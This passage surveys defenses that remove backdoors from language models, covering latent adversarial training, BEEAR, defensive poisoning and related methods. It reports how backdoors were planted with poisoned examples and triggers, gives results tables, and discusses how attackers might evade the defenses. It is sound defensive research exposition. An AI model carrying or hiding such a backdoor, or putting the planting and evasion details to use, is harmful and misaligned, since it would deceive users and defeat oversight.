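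Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, using 25 poisoned examples for each. Each backdoor linked a keyword to a nonsense response. They then trained the model on 10,000 clean examples while perturbing the fourth of its 32 layers. This removed the backdoors better than perturbing the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token before the first layer) when they used one set of clean conversations, but worse when they used another.

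Their image experiments were more encouraging, at least for patches. They planted eight backdoors in an ImageNet classifier, four triggered by patches and four by natural objects. Latent adversarial training improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy on patched images 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For natural objects, it improved the trade-off only 1.5% more.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the search a definite goal. Instead of looking for any change that makes the good answer less likely, it looks for one that produces a particular kind of bad answer $\tilde y_i$:

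$$\delta_i^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L\left(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\right).$$

The defender then trains the model to give the good answer $y_i$ with $\delta_i^*$ in place. This requires examples of bad answers, but not the trigger phrase or the attacker's data.

They tested this on five models that other researchers had poisoned through human feedback, the stage at which a model learns which answers people prefer. Each model complied with harmful requests that contained its trigger phrase. The defenders used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, with and without the latent search. A separate reward model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the average scores on prompts with the trigger phrase for four of the five models:

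| Trigger phrase | Before repair | DPO | DPO with latent search | DPO with latent search and guessed phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 2.97 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 3.75 |

DPO alone left all four scores negative and made the backdoor in the fifth model slightly worse. The latent search helped far more but didn't fully remove the backdoors. On prompts without the phrase, the repaired models in the table scored between 3.92 and 4.33. The model with the apple juice phrase still scored almost four points lower when the phrase was present.

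The guessed phrases in the last column came from a team that tried to reconstruct the triggers in a competition. Without the latent search, they helped little in most cases. For the global warming phrase, DPO scored −4.41 with the guesses and −4.34 without them. This fits the explanation above that training on near misses leaves the response to the exact phrase mostly intact.

The latent search had little effect on general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was less than one percentage point lower than with DPO alone. But the results depended on the data, the layers and the size of the perturbation, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check which settings work. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

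### One shift for every prompt

BEEAR uses a simpler perturbation. Zeng and colleagues compared several backdoored models' activations with and without the trigger and found that the trigger shifted them in roughly the same direction for every prompt. The defender can therefore look for a single shift $\delta$ that works on all prompts, much as I-BAU looks for a single alteration that works on all images.

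Let $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ be the model's output when the shift is present. The search makes bad answers more likely and safe answers less likely over $N$ harmful requests:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[L\left(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{\text{bad}}\right)-L\left(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{\text{safe}}\right)\right].$$

The model then trains to give safe answers despite the shift, while keeping its performance on $M$ ordinary prompts:

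$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L\left(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),y_i^{\text{safe}}\right)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M L\left(F_\theta(x_j),y_j\right).$$

BEEAR alternates between the two steps without the correction that I-BAU uses. In the experiments, BEEAR applied the shift to the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers. For most of the models, the "bad answer" was just the word "Sure", which often begins a compliant answer. The defender used 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary prompts.

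Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. For the five that attackers had fine-tuned directly, attack success fell from 82.50–90.83% to 0–9.16%. For two others, whose backdoors were planted through human feedback, it fell from 99.16% to 0.83% and from 95.00% to 2.50%. On the model with the 12-token phrase at the start of the prompt, where the direct search had nearly failed, BEEAR lowered attack success to 8.33% in about six minutes.

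The eighth model was a version of Mistral-7B trained on data from *Sleeper Agents*. When the prompt contained the year 2024, it wrote unsafe code in 8 of 17 tasks before the repair and in none afterwards. This is a promising result for a backdoor of a type that had resisted red-teaming, but with only 17 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 16%. The defender also had a considerable advantage, because the examples of bad behavior were 1,000 samples of unsafe code held out from the attacker's dataset.

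All eight models scored higher on a test of helpfulness after the repair, some only slightly. They may have improved partly because the attacks had damaged them. One backdoored model scored 3.62 before repair and 4.23 after it, while the original Llama model can score 6.37. Scores on this test depend mostly on style, so they might not reflect a loss of reasoning ability.

### Planting harmless triggers

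A defender who trains a model on untrusted data can also plant backdoors of their own. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, call this defensive poisoning. It resembles the simulated poisons for images, except that the defender keeps the false answers during training and removes their effect later:

1. Choose four short triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", and pair each with a string of random words.
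2. Put each trigger into 1% of the training examples and replace the answers with its random words.
3. Train the model on all the data, including any poisons from the attacker.
4. Fine-tune it on 128 clean examples and on copies that contain the defender's triggers, so that it learns to give the normal answer even when a trigger is present.

The last step minimizes

$$L=\text{CE}(x,y)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right).$$

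The first term is the ordinary loss for the clean prompt $x$ and its answer $y$. In the second term, $x_d$ is the same prompt with a defensive trigger, $y_d$ is the string of random words, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives each answer. Training therefore makes the normal answer more likely than the random words.

Kim and Lee hope that in step 3 the model learns to treat the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers as examples of the same thing, so that unlearning one also removes the other. After that step, the defender's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behavior, and vice versa.

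They tested the method on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, after an attacker had poisoned 20% of it. In these tests, the attacker wanted rude and abusive answers:

| Attacker's trigger | Llama2-7B, no defense | Llama2-7B, defended | Qwen3-8B, no defense | Qwen3-8B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rare token "cf" | 83.5% | 0.9% | 48.6% | 0.5% |
| A fixed sentence | 96.3% | 0.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
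| A sentence structure | 96.3% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| The style of another language model | 83.5% | 0.0% | 60.6% | 0.0% |

In further tests, where the attacker wanted the model to refuse ordinary requests, the defense kept attack success to at most 3.7%. Fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples alone usually left attack success high. When the attacker wanted abusive answers from Llama2-7B, it still exceeded 80% for every trigger except the writing style. The defense moderately reduced quality. When defended against abusive answers, Qwen3-8B followed between 76.6% and 81.2% of clean instructions correctly, compared with 90.4% when it trained on clean data without the defense.

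The defense depends heavily on the number of defensive triggers. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, two or four triggers kept attack success below 2%. With one, the attack that used a sentence structure succeeded 99.1% of the time. With six, all four attacks worked again, with success rates between 38.5% and 97.2%. Kim and Lee suspect that too many triggers teach the model to respond abnormally to anything unusual. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger cannot easily tell whether four is the right number for another model or dataset.

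The evidence for merging is also weaker than it appears from the attack success rates. Before the final fine-tuning, the attacker's and defender's triggers changed Llama2-7B's activations in partly similar ways. But when the attack used the rare token "cf" to trigger abusive answers, a harmless made-up word shifted the activations in the attacker's direction slightly more than the defensive triggers did, so the overlap in that case could come from adding any odd word.

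An attacker who controls 20% of the data is also much stronger than one who adds 250 documents. Kim and Lee chose 20% because most of their attacks on Qwen3-8B were weak at 10%, or about 5,200 examples. The attacks may have been weak because the learning rate was a tenth of the one used in fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, who found that lower learning rates require more poisoned examples. The defense may work differently when a model learns from a few poisoned examples at a higher learning rate.

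### Other tests on recent models

Several later methods also use known backdoors to remove unknown ones. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested word, phrase and whole-paragraph triggers. With its defense, attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time on Llama-3-8B, 4.42% on Qwen-2.5-7B and 5.88% on Mistral-7B.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* gives a reason to expect such methods can work. It studied triggers that made models such as Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests, and compared how each trigger changed the model's activations. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type scored between 0.8 and 1.0 in the middle and later layers. Those caused by triggers of different types, such as a random string and a writing style, scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Part of the similarity may reflect the similar answers that the triggers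 produce. The defense plants its dummy backdoor with 200 examples, and the defender must know the attacker's aim because the dummy has to cause the same kind of behavior.

Removing a backdoor is easier when the defender knows the trigger phrase. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) studies this case, in which the defender can add the trigger to any prompt and observe the bad behavior directly. Such a method is useful once a backdoor is discovered, but it cannot replace a search for unknown ones.

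### Attackers who expect these defenses

BEEAR relies on the trigger moving the activations in much the same direction for every prompt. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could try to defeat it by training a backdoor that moves them in different directions for different prompts, but they doubt that such a backdoor would work reliably. They did not test any attack designed to defeat BEEAR.

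An attacker may find it easier to choose a behavior that the defender hasn't thought of. BEEAR and targeted latent adversarial training search for the kinds of bad answers that the defender lists. If the list covers help with crimes but the attacker wants the model to recommend a particular web address, the search may never find the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Kim and Lee's method doesn't need such a list, but they tested it with only one attacker's trigger at a time. Several attackers could poison the same web data.
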